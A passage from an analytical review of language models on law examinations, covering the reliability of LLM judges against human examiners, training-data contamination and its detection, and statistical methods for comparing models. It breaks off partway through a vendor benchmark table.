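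The best judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had an SPA of 0.856 with the highlighted passages and 0.723 without them. The passages made little difference to some other judges and lowered the SPA of a few. Adding them reduced Gemma 3 27B's SPA from 0.819 to 0.749 and GPT-4.1-nano's from 0.542 to 0.372. Random marks would average about 0.5 on pairs whose order the lawyers were certain of.

An SPA of 0.856 is fairly good evidence that the judge can rank models. It doesn't measure how strict the judge is, since a judge that added two points to every answer would get the same SPA. Chlapanis and colleagues report that the best of 13 models scored higher than the average expert but not higher than the 95th percentile of experts. Strictness affects that comparison unless the same grader marks both the people and the models.

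In Taiwan, Chen and colleagues also gave their 13 models 117 essay questions from the examinations for lawyers, judges and prosecutors. The Ministry of Examination publishes the points that graders look for. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each marked every answer against these points, giving 70–100% of a point's marks if it was correct, 30–70% if it was partial, up to 30% if it was wrong and none if it was missing. The final score is the average of the two judges' marks.

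Five models passed the threshold for lawyers, which is roughly 350 out of 900 on the legal subjects. Qwen3-235B scored highest, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 also came close to the average score of successful candidates. No model reached the threshold for judges and prosecutors, which only about the top 5–10% of candidates meet. The top 3% of candidates scored over 100 points more than Qwen3-235B.

Qwen3-235B's first place is surprising, because the judges labelled 115 of its points correct, compared with 166 for GPT-5. If every point carried equal weight and each label earned the middle of its band, GPT-5 would get about 42% of the marks and Qwen3-235B about 37%. The published ranking must therefore depend on how the judges set marks within the bands, how the points and subjects are weighted, or which years count. (The label counts cover five years and the examination scores only four.)

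Chen and colleagues caution that an AI judge marked the models while human graders marked the candidates, and that their test is mainly useful for seeing whether models cover the expected points. They support the use of LLM judges by citing other research, in which marks from models with detailed guides correlated with expert marks at 0.78 to 0.93. But correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is stricter or more lenient than the experts, and a Polish study shows how much that can matter.

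### A committee and a judge disagree

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Its entrance examination is open only to qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience, so it is not a bar examination. In the written part, candidates receive the facts of a case and have two hours to write a judgment.

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave the exam to three models that could look up statutes and past decisions. The official committee marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o, which was given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, also marked them.

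| Model | Legal provisions, out of 30: committee / GPT-4o | Language, out of 10: committee / GPT-4o | Total, out of 100: committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (Polish open-weight model) | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

A pass requires 50 points and no fundamental errors. GPT-4o passed all three models, but the committee failed them all. The committee and GPT-4o nearly agreed on the language of the two larger models, but not on the law. The committee found irrelevant case law, misapplied provisions and citations of nonexistent articles. It concluded that GPT-4.1 had raised a legal problem that was not in the case. Its members admitted that the judgments had at first looked correct to them too.

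The correlation between the two sets of totals is 0.80, within the range that Chen and colleagues cite in support of LLM judges, but GPT-4o's marks were on average 63 points higher than the committee's. Three scripts are far too few to estimate a correlation properly, but the example shows that an LLM judge's marks can correlate highly with the committee's and still give every candidate the wrong result.

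The study's evidence is too narrow to support its title. It tested one judge, GPT-4o, on three answers to one case, and GPT-4o was a poor choice. Pires and colleagues had already rejected it for marking because it made addition errors and once awarded 2 points for a question worth 1.25. A stronger judge might have detected the false citations.

The committee's marks may also contain errors. Karp and colleagues report that it criticised Claude for naming a one-member panel where the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several members where the case needed one. The two criticisms cannot both be right, though the mistake may be in the paper rather than the marking. The committee probably also knew it was marking AI output, since the models were tested separately, after the human candidates.

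### Do human examiners agree?

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) tested the human grading standard in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Three qualified Thai bar examiners wrote a mock examination with three questions on partnership and company law, each worth 10 points. The researchers gave it to 42 law students and practitioners and eight language models, put all the answers in the same kind of booklet, and shuffled them. The examiners did not know that any of the answers came from a model.

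Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30, one point below the best human. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and the other five models scored between 8 and 12. The human average was 12.0. With the usual pass mark of 15, three of the eight models and 15 of the 42 people passed. The paper's text counts only two passing models, but its table of scores shows three. Each examiner marked all 50 answers to one question, so a strict examiner would have affected people and models alike.

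All three examiners then marked the same 15 answers without seeing each other's marks. One answer addressed whether a company whose directors had changed still had to pay for goods. The candidate reached the right conclusion and discussed good faith, but did not cite section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the exception that decides the case. The examiners gave this answer marks of 1, 7 and 8.

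The three examiners agreed that the answer failed to cite the decisive section, but not on how much that mattered. Thailand's marking rules allow 0–1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7–8 for one with good reasoning. They don't specify which range applies when a candidate explains the right idea without citing the decisive section. The strict examiner treated the missing citation as fatal, while the other two treated it as a small flaw.

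Three LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5 respectively. Their marks differed by at most half a point, but no examiner gave either mark. The examiners' average was 5.3, so a researcher who compared the judges only with that average would conclude that they were very accurate.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

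α = 1 − *D<sub>o</sub>*/*D<sub>e</sub>*,

where *D<sub>o</sub>* is the disagreement between graders on the same answers and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected if the marks had nothing to do with which answer they belonged to. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Over the 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three judges. With so few answers, the 95% intervals are wide, from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the judges.

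Three answers that omit the same citation account for most of the gap in alpha between the examiners and the LLM judges. Without those answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the LLM judges, so the human graders were about as consistent as the models where the rules were clear.

High agreement between LLM judges doesn't make their marks accurate, because the judges can share the same errors. Language models learn from much of the same text, and these judges were also given the same model answer. Without it, their alpha fell to 0.47, so much of their agreement came from the shared answer and not from independent legal analysis.

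Adding more LLM judges did not reproduce the strict examiner's low scores. Of 26 models, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of at least 5 points. The lowest average from any model was 2.3, compared with 1.3 from the strict examiner. Some judges had more basic faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 used only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5, for all 15 answers, and GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks for a correct conclusion almost regardless of the reasoning.

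Teams usually choose an LLM judge by its agreement with the average human mark. That would make this problem worse because, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out, they would reject any model that marked answers as the minority of graders did. A team could instead publish each human grader's marks and show how the result changes under the strict and lenient readings.

### Failing in Japan, passing in Taiwan

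The Japanese academics rated 162 of 189 answers poor, while the LLM judges in the Taiwanese study gave five models scores above the pass mark for lawyers. The two studies used different models, examinations and graders, so this difference alone doesn't show that the LLM judges were too generous.

The choice of models explains part of the difference in results, because the models that did best in Taiwan were mostly newer than any the Japanese academics marked. Both studies tested GPT-4o, in slightly different versions. It scored 16–18 out of 100 in Japan, and its labels in Taiwan convert to about 29% of the marks by the mid-band calculation used above. GPT-5 got about 42% by the same calculation.

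The marking scales explain another part of the difference, and the scores are much closer together than "fail" and "pass" suggest. The Taiwanese pass mark is only about 39% of the points for legal subjects, while anything below 42 is poor on the Japanese scale. Claude 3 Opus's 37.1 in Japan would be just short of a pass in Taiwan, and GPT-5's roughly 42% in Taiwan would be on the border between poor and adequate in Japan.

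GPT-4o's higher score in Taiwan could reflect lenient judges or easier questions. GPT-5's estimated margin over the pass mark is only about three percentage points, so even slight leniency could have turned a fail into a pass. The Polish judge's scores were 51 to 77 points too high, though it was a weaker model with a less detailed marking guide.

The Thai results are the best evidence that newer models can pass written law questions under human marking, because the examiners marked people and models together without knowing which was which. They also suggest that much of the Japanese result is due to the age of the models. But they come from only three questions in one area of law, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed by one point. Official examiners could test whether the Taiwanese passes are real by marking a few dozen of the models' answers blind, mixed in with scripts from candidates who narrowly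 passed or failed.

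## Training-data overlap with past papers

A model can also do well on a past paper because its training data contained that paper. Researchers call this training-data overlap, or contamination. Developers rarely release their training data, so outsiders usually have to rely on indirect evidence of overlap.

### Four things a model may have seen

The table uses the US sample question about the neighbour who will testify that a train always whistles at the crossing.

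| Text in the training data | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The question with its answer | A forum post that reprints the question and gives the answer as C | The model can recall the answer without applying any law |
| The question alone | A scanned booklet without its key | The wording is familiar, but there is no answer to recall |
| A paraphrase or commentary | A study guide that works through a similar case about a railway | The model may recognise the solution in new wording |
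| The underlying law | Rule 406 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which admits evidence of an organisation's routine practice | The model still has to apply the rule to the facts |

Training on exam questions with their answers inflates a model's score most unfairly, since a candidate who had both in advance would be cheating. Training on the questions alone helps less, unless the answers appear elsewhere in the training data and the model has connected the two. Commentary is harder to judge. General commentary is fair preparation, since candidates also read study guides and practise on old papers, but a discussion of the test question itself can give away the answer. Training on the underlying law is fair, since candidates spend months learning it and a model could hardly be expected to pass without it.

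*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching very large text collections, traces some copies of test questions on the web to online quizzes that reuse them and others to blogs and papers that quote one as an example. Research on bar exams also adds copies. Shin's paper, for instance, prints three questions from Japan's 2024 examination with their official answers. Developers can delete exact copies from their training data, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions remain and may still lead a model to the answer.

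### Searching for copies

OpenAI could search GPT-4's training data for the exam questions. It removed spaces and symbols from the questions and the training texts, then picked three random 50-character strings from each question. If any of the three appeared in a training text, the question counted as contaminated. OpenAI reports 0% overlap for the bar exam, so it excluded no questions and the score stayed at 298.

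This is good evidence against word-for-word copies but weaker evidence against edited ones. A string of 50 characters, not counting spaces, covers about 11 words. If one word in ten were changed at random, each string would stay intact about 31% of the time, and the check would catch the copy about 68% of the time. With one word in five changed, it would catch the copy only about 24% of the time. OpenAI also did not check the much smaller dataset it used in the last stage of training, though it thought overlap there was unlikely.

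It is also unclear exactly what OpenAI checked. Its partners ran the bar exam, and its results table lists the exam as having 400 questions, when 400 is the number of points available.

The check ignored the answers, so a match doesn't prove that a model had an advantage. On the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, 39 of 100 questions matched. GPT-4 got 64% of those right and 84% of the others. The matched questions may have been harder, or the matches may have come from reading passages that also appear elsewhere.

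*Caveat Lector* (2024), a critical article on language models in legal practice, argues that one must assume GPT-4 may have seen all earlier bar questions and their answers. It also wrongly states that OpenAI's documentation does not mention whether the company checked the bar exam for overlap; the report's appendix lists an overlap of 0%. The broader worry is still reasonable, because nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the check.

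A team without access to a model's training data can choose an exam that the model is unlikely to have learned from. Bommarito and Katz picked a practice exam whose answer key is a table of letters at the back, with no explanations. To learn the answers from that document, a model would have had to connect each letter with a question many pages earlier. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) makes a similar argument about medical exams whose questions and keys are in separate files, but notes that doctors may have discussed the questions online even before the official papers appeared.

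Outsiders can also check for overlap by searching the web for test questions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took nine questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and searched for the opening of each question. They flagged a question if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 71 of the 513 questions (13.8%).

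OpenAI found an overlap of only about 0.6% between MMLU and GPT-4's training data. A web search measures something different, because a page that is online in 2026 may not have existed when OpenAI trained GPT-4, and a developer may have filtered it out of a newer model's data. A search can also miss pages that were in the training data but have since disappeared, or that the search engine doesn't rank highly.

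*BenchMarker* (2026) describes a similar search in which a language model judges whether the results contain the question, either verbatim or nearly so. The search doesn't flag pages that contain only the knowledge needed to answer it. This is the right distinction for a bar exam, since flagging every page that explains Rule 406 would treat ordinary legal study as contamination.

Reddy and Karmakar estimate that overlap raised MMLU accuracy by about 4 percentage points. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it, by multiplying the reported accuracy of 74% by the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4. If a model had recalled the answer to every flagged question, and without recall would have done as well on those questions as on the rest, the gain would be 4.2 points. Their estimate is therefore close to the most that this amount of overlap could produce.

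### Changing the question

If a model has memorised a question's wording, changing the wording should lower its score. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 other MMLU questions in two ways. One version used different words, and the other also described key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. On the professional law questions, average accuracy fell from 63.5% to 43.7% on the indirect versions.

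That large fall in law is weak evidence of memorisation, because it comes from only about 17 questions and amounts to roughly three more wrong answers per model. Rewriting a legal question can also accidentally change its correct answer, for example if "knew" becomes "should have known", and the paper describes no human check of the rewritten questions. GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, scored 67.7% on them, up from 58.8% on the originals, perhaps because its own wording was easier for it to process.

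The paper's explanation for the fall also conflicts with its data. It describes law as one of the subjects with the most overlap, but no law subject is among the 15 that its web search flagged most often. The average fall across all subjects is 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another, although both are supposed to cover the same six models.

A score that stays stable when questions are reworded doesn't rule out overlap, because a model that learned the solution from a commentary may recognise it in any wording. Moving the correct answer from C to A, or adding more wrong options as LEXam does, has the same limitation. It can stop a model from relying on a memorised letter, but the model may still use a memorised explanation.

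In another test, the model has to restore a hidden part of the question. In one version, it sees the correct answer and has to write a missing wrong option. On average, the six models reproduced the option word for word 14% of the time and matched at least half of its words 46% of the time. In the other version, they had to fill in one missing word from the question, and got it right 47% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar counted success on either version as a sign of memorisation and flagged 72.5% of questions.

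That figure is probably much too high. It comes from comparing the missing-word results with a random draw from the vocabulary, which would succeed about 0.002% of the time. But language models are trained to predict words from context, so a model can often restore "negligence" to a question it has never seen. A better baseline would be the same test on newly written questions of the same kind.

### Questions that nobody has released

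A team can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping its questions private. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, built the Bar Exam QA dataset from 1,195 historical MBE questions and 1,815 practice questions from a 2013 workbook by Barbri, a bar-preparation company. *EvidenceRL* (2026) dates the historical questions to sittings between 1972 and 1998.

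The historical questions are already widely available, including in a training file that comes with MMLU. Zheng and colleagues released these questions but kept the Barbri questions private because of copyright. The dataset's page, reglab's *Bar Exam QA*, likewise offers only the historical set. Zheng and colleagues consider the Barbri questions more likely to be new to a model because, to their knowledge, no earlier dataset had included them.

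"More likely" is the right level of confidence. The workbook had been on sale for over a decade, and someone could have scanned it and posted it online. It also explains its answers, so a copy would be more useful to a model than the bare answer key that Bommarito and Katz relied on.

Zheng and colleagues report answer accuracy only for the two sets combined, so readers can't compare a model's accuracy on each. GPT-4o-mini got 49.7% without any legal texts to consult. The historical questions, which had been online for years, make up about 40% of the total, so a model that had memorised all of them and guessed on the rest would have scored about 55%. GPT-4o-mini scored less, so it can't have memorised all the historical questions.

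Releasing the Barbri questions would make scores from models trained afterward harder to trust, but would not affect scores from models trained earlier. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new test sets to other sites and into other datasets. Restricting access helps only partly, because questions can still leak indirectly. For example, a developer might train one model on another's output.

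A private set also has to be large enough to detect the effect of overlap. Chlapanis and colleagues held back the 22 Greek questions from 2024 and planned to add new exam papers every year. If each answer is marked right or wrong, a score on 22 questions has a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

### Papers sat after the training cutoff

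Bar examiners write new questions for every sitting, so a recent paper can serve as an unseen test. If a model does much better on papers from before its training cutoff than on later ones, it may have memorised some of the older answers.

The 2023 study by Choi and colleagues allows a trial of this method. They rewrote questions from five Japanese papers as 915 true/false statements, or about 180 a year. They don't name the exact version of GPT-4, but *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* gives September 2021 as the end of the training data for both the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo (ChatGPT in the table). If that date applies to their GPT-4, the 2019, 2020 and 2021 papers came before the cutoff and the other two after it. The table also gives the average examinee's share of the points on each whole paper.

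| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, statements correct | 63.2% | 62.8% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| ChatGPT, statements correct | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 57.2% |
| Average examinee, share of points | 68% | 62% | 67% | 66% | 68% |

GPT-4 averaged 63.4% on the three papers from before its training cutoff and 65.5% on the two from after it. The higher score on the newer papers might seem to show that it had memorised nothing.

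But the sample is too small for that conclusion. With about 549 older and 366 newer statements, the standard error of the change is

√(0.634 × 0.366/549 + 0.655 × 0.345/366) ≈ 3.2 points.

The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8, and correcting for statements that share a question would widen it.

Suppose GPT-4 had memorised the answers to one in ten of the older statements. It would have got about 63% of those right anyway, so its score on the older papers would have risen by only 3.7 points, or about one standard error, which this test would usually miss. If it had memorised half of the older statements, the gain would have been about 18 points, which would be hard to miss. The results are therefore good evidence against wholesale memorisation but weak evidence against a modest amount.

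Differences in difficulty make the result even less certain. If the newer papers were four points easier for GPT-4, that would hide a four-point fall. Judging by the human averages, they were only about one point easier, but human scores are an imperfect measure of difficulty for GPT-4. The average examinee's score fell by six points from 2019 to 2020, while GPT-4's hardly changed. ChatGPT isn't a useful control either, because it has the same training cutoff and scored close to chance. A better control would be a model whose training data ended after all five papers were released. If that model did better relative to GPT-4 on the 2022 and 2023 papers than on the earlier ones, difficulty alone would be a poor explanation.

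A lower score on exams published after a model's training cutoff would not prove that the model had memorised earlier ones. The newer exam could be harder, or it could test a law that changed after the model's training. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 0.338 on questions from the 2023 advanced paper of India's engineering entrance examinations and 0.396 on the rest of the dataset. The study treats this gap as small and concludes that there was little overlap with the training data, while noting that some older exams, such as the 2017 one, were easier.

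Shin's test of GPT-4.1 on the 2024 Japanese paper is less likely to be affected by training-data overlap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2024, and its documentation page, *GPT-4.1*, specifies 1 June. Candidates sat the examination in July, about six weeks after the cutoff. OpenAI released the model the following April and could have used newer text in the last stages of training, but the base model scored 67 points out of 175, which does not suggest that it knew the answers.

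Shin's fine-tuning on earlier exam papers was fair preparation, much like a candidate practicing on them. Some of the 2024 questions probably test the same statutes and cases as earlier ones, which helps both people and models.

The protection applies only to models trained before the paper came out. Anyone can now download the 2024 questions and answers, so Claude Opus 5.5's near-perfect score on that paper could partly reflect recall. It did almost as well on the July 2026 paper. If its training data ended before then, this suggests that recall made little difference.

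Even a brand-new examination paper offers no protection if the model can search the web, because it may find the official key or a preparation school's answers soon after the examination. *BenchMarker* describes this risk for models with search, which can find a question online and repeat its answer. A team can turn search off or run the test before anyone publishes the answers. To test a system that needs legal sources, the team can supply a fixed collection of statutes and cases from before the examination date.

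### When models have seen different amounts

Overlap does more damage to a comparison when one model has seen more of the test than another. Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of new questions correctly, has seen a random share *o* of the test, and recalls the right answer to every question it has seen. Its expected score is

*s* = *p* + *o*(1 − *p*).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new questions | 70% | 78% |
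| Score if both have seen 30% of the test | 79.0% | 84.6% |
| Score if A has seen 60% and B 10% | 88.0% | 80.2% |

If both models were equally exposed to past papers in training, both scores are too high and the gap shrinks from 8 points to 5.6, but the better model still leads. With unequal exposure, the weaker model leads by almost 8 points. Equal exposure can be relied on to preserve the ranking only if the models also remember equally well, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* notes that larger models can memorise more text word for word.

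A study of tax law suggests that exposure can vary widely. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on SARA, a public set of short US tax cases. They showed each model an original case with three reworded versions and a "none of the above" option, and asked it to pick the original. They put the original in positions the model tended to avoid, and corrected the result for guessing.

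They then changed the amounts of money in the cases, the numbers in the tax rules, or both, and calculated new answers with a program. The table gives the estimated overlap for five models and their accuracy on true/false questions that involve calculation. Every model had the relevant statutes in its prompt.

| Model | Estimated overlap | Original | New amounts | New rules | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
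| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92.0% | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 67.1–73.0% | 96% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7–61.0% | 98% | 84% | 85% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37.0% | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29.0% | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-4.1 by 19 points on the original questions but trails it by 9 when both the amounts and the rules are new. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that training-data overlap substantially inflated scores on the original questions.

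The overlap estimates may be too high, especially for the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reworded the original cases, which people had written. A capable model might pick out the human version by its style, or work out which text the others were based on, without having seen the dataset.

The reversal is also suspicious. The false statements in the changed sets are wrong by only about 1–5% of the tax due, so judging them should require an accurate calculation. GPT-4.1's 84% on these true/false questions is therefore hard to reconcile with its score on a related set with new amounts and rules, where it had to calculate the tax itself and got only 32% of the answers exactly right. Gemini 3 Pro got 73% on the same calculations, and its lead of about 40 points over GPT-4.1 was similar before the amounts and rules were changed. Overlap may well have raised Gemini's true/false score, but it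 poorly explains Gemini's much larger lead in calculating tax.

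## Comparing one model with another

Two equally good models can score differently for several reasons, including unequal exposure to past exam papers. A difference in scores reflects a difference in ability only if both models answered the same questions under the same marking rule, with prompts suited to each, the same tools and a similar allowance for reasoning. The difference must also be too large to attribute to chance. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

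### Different questions, marking and settings

GPT-3.5's 50.3% on the MBE, reported in an earlier study, and GPT-4's 75.7% come from different practice exams, so the 25-point difference between them is not a reliable measure of improvement. When Katz and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same exam as GPT-4, it averaged 45.1%, a gap of almost 31 points. They add that GPT-3.5's averages over all prompts and settings in the earlier study were only 42–46%.

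The change of exam affected GPT-3.5's subject scores even more. The model's score fell from 63% to 46% in evidence, its best subject on the first exam, and rose from 35% to 50% in criminal law, its worst. Its subject scores on the first exam were therefore a poor guide to its strengths on the second.

Changes in marking can shift scores just as much. In *LegalScope*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 28 model configurations on 861 law-exam questions from four countries and 276 tasks drawn from Chinese court cases. While developing a marking guide for the court-case tasks, they had an automatic grader mark the same 200 answers with three versions of the guide. The average was 76.8 out of 100 with the first version, 56.3 with a stricter second version and 71.3 with the final one. A lawyer's average for the same answers was 75.5. Two teams using the first two versions would have reported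 averages about 20 points apart for the same answers.

The reasoning setting can determine which of two models scores higher. On the exam questions, GPT-5.5 scored 88.0 on high reasoning and 79.7 on medium, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.6. GPT-5.5 was also the grader, so its grades might have been biased towards its own style, but human reviewers who marked 80 of the questions produced the same ranking, with 85.0 for GPT-5.5 on high, 83.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 75.9 for GPT-5.5 on medium. Han and colleagues caution that these contrasts do not isolate the effect of reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well on its low setting as on its default, so the eight-point difference between GPT-5.5's settings may not occur in other models.

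Tools also affect comparisons between models. XLaw-JP-27B beat Shin's best version of GPT-4.1 by about 34 points on Japan's 2024 short-answer paper, but it had access to legal texts and used a vote among several answers. The result is useful for choosing a complete system, but it is poor evidence that the underlying model is better than GPT-4.1.

Using the same prompt for every model doesn't guarantee a fair test either. In Cao and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 beat Claude Opus 4.1 (without reasoning) when the prompt contained no examples but lost to it when the prompt contained four, largely because the scoring program could then parse all of Opus 4.1's replies. A team that uses the same prompt throughout should check that every model can follow it.

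### How much a prompt can change GPT-4's score

Martínez tested whether temperature and prompt affected GPT-4's MBE score. He ran the model five times with each combination of five temperatures from 0 to 1 and the two prompts from the original study. Both prompts asked for a ranking of the best three answers, and one also asked for a justification and legal authority. Neither the temperature nor the choice between these prompts had a significant effect on accuracy. With ten runs at each temperature, a difference of more than three or four points would probably have shown up, but a smaller one could have been missed.

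The two prompts were quite similar, so he also tried two that differed more. The minimal one was "Please answer the following question", followed by the question and its options. In the other, he told GPT-4 that it was taking the bar exam, gave a template for the reply, and included several MBE questions with sample answers and explanations. He ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.5.

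| Prompt | Accuracy (95% interval) | Scaled MBE score | Percentile among first-time examinees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 70.9% (68.1–73.7%) | about 150 | 64th |
| Original two prompts | 75.6% (74.7–76.4%) | 158 | 79th |
| Worked examples with explanations | 79.5% (77.1–82.1%) | about 164 | 87th |

The gap of 8.6 percentage points between the bare prompt and the one with worked examples is about 17 questions out of 200. Martínez tested the gap with a regression that allowed for the difficulty of each question, and chance would produce one this large less than once in 10,000 tests. With the written half unchanged at 140 points, GPT-4 would total 290 or 304, so it would still pass everywhere. But if these were the scores of two different models, the one with 304 would look clearly better.

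The experiment doesn't show which part of the longer prompt helped, because the examples, explanations, template and mention of the bar exam all changed together. The longer prompt also used the settings that had scored highest in the earlier runs on the same questions, which may have slightly exaggerated its advantage.

### The best of many prompts

Choosing a prompt by its score on the test itself makes the reported score too high, even if every prompt is equally good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It happens because some prompts will suit the particular questions by chance, and the highest-scoring prompt is likely to be one of them.

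The size of the bias depends on how many prompts a team tries. If *m* prompts have the same true accuracy, the highest score will exceed it on average by about

σ √(1 − *r*) *e<sub>m</sub>*,

where σ is the standard error of one score, *r* is the correlation between the errors in two prompts' scores, and *e<sub>m</sub>* is the average maximum of *m* random draws from a standard bell curve. This maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.35 for seven and 1.87 for 20. The correlation matters because an easy set of questions helps every prompt, and only the remaining luck separates them.

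On 200 items at an accuracy of 50%, the standard error of a score is 3.5 points. With a correlation of 0.75 between prompts' scores, the best of seven equally good prompts would score 2.4 points above its true accuracy on average, and the best of 20 would score 3.3 points above. Bommarito and Katz chose among seven prompt styles using the same exam on which they reported GPT-3.5's score of 50.3%. The winning style beat the 42–46% averages by more than 2.4 points, so part of its advantage was probably real, but measuring how much would require a new exam.

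The bias from reporting a model's score on its best prompt may largely cancel out if both models get the same number of prompts, but not if a developer tries 20 prompts on its own model and only one on a competitor's. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, with the scores they got over many plausible prompts. Most of the published scores were above the median, which is a sign of such selection. This can happen unintentionally if developers simply report the result from the prompt that worked best during development.

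A team can avoid the bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. For the MBE, it could choose the prompt on an older practice exam and report the score on a newer one. If it has only one exam, it can split the questions, but testing on 100 items instead of 200 makes the standard error about 40% larger.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to waste fewer questions. After the prompt search ends, the team fixes a shortlist of prompts and takes a fresh set of questions. A program splits this set many times, each time using one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to measure how well the weighted prompts do, and then averages the results. The team tested the method with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Reporting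 the winning prompt's score could overstate performance and even change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

### Counting only the disagreements

When two models answer the same questions, a researcher can compare them question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the advantage with exam scores. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both models take the same exam, a difference in exam difficulty can't explain the gap, so the same ten points are stronger evidence that the second model is better.

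The standard error of the difference reflects this:

SE<sub>A−B</sub>² = SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r* SE<sub>A</sub>SE<sub>B</sub>,

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. If they tend to find the same questions hard, *r* is positive and the standard error shrinks. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by half. (Miller, who recommends this method, works through such a case and gets a reduction of a third, apparently through an arithmetic slip.)

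For answers that are simply right or wrong, the usual method is McNemar's test. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. The test therefore uses only *b*, the number that A alone gets right, and *c*, the number that B alone gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is like a coin flip. A common version of the test, used for instance in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), calculates

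χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

A value above 3.84 means that chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than 5% of the time. When *b* + *c* is small, it is safer to calculate the coin-flip probability exactly, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does in comparing a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1.

In each case of the invented example below, model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and model B gets 72, but the number of questions both get wrong varies.

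| | Mostly shared errors | Mostly separate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 60 |
| Only A right | 10 | 20 |
| Only B right | 2 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 18 | 8 |
| χ² | 49/12 = 4.08 | 49/32 = 1.53 |
| Probability of so uneven a split by chance | 4% | 22% |

Each model has the same accuracy in both columns, but only the left column gives significant evidence that A is better. A researcher who knew only the two accuracies would have to treat them as independent samples. The gap would then be 1.3 standard errors, so the researcher would miss the significant difference in the left column.

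Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of one model's score. Readers who lack the question-level data can use this as a rule of thumb. For two models near 90% on a 200-item MBE, the standard error is 2.1 points, so the gap has to be about four points, or eight questions, to be significant. Without pairing, the gap would have to be about six points.

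Repeated runs are also more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score, because pairing removes most of the variation in question difficulty and often leaves mainly the randomness in each model's answers. On a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging over runs together cut the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

McNemar's test doesn't work for Japanese items with partial credit, because it requires each answer to be marked either right or wrong. For these items, a researcher can calculate the difference between the two models' points on each item, then the standard error of the average difference.

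### Descrybe's test of its own product

In a March 2026 benchmark, Descrybe (2026), a startup that sells legal research software, tested its own new system, DescrybeLM, against three general-purpose models on the 200 questions of NCBE's MBE Complete Practice Exam. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals.

| System | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DescrybeLM | 200 | 100% | 98–100% |
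| ChatGPT 5.2 | 187 | 93.5% | 89–96% |
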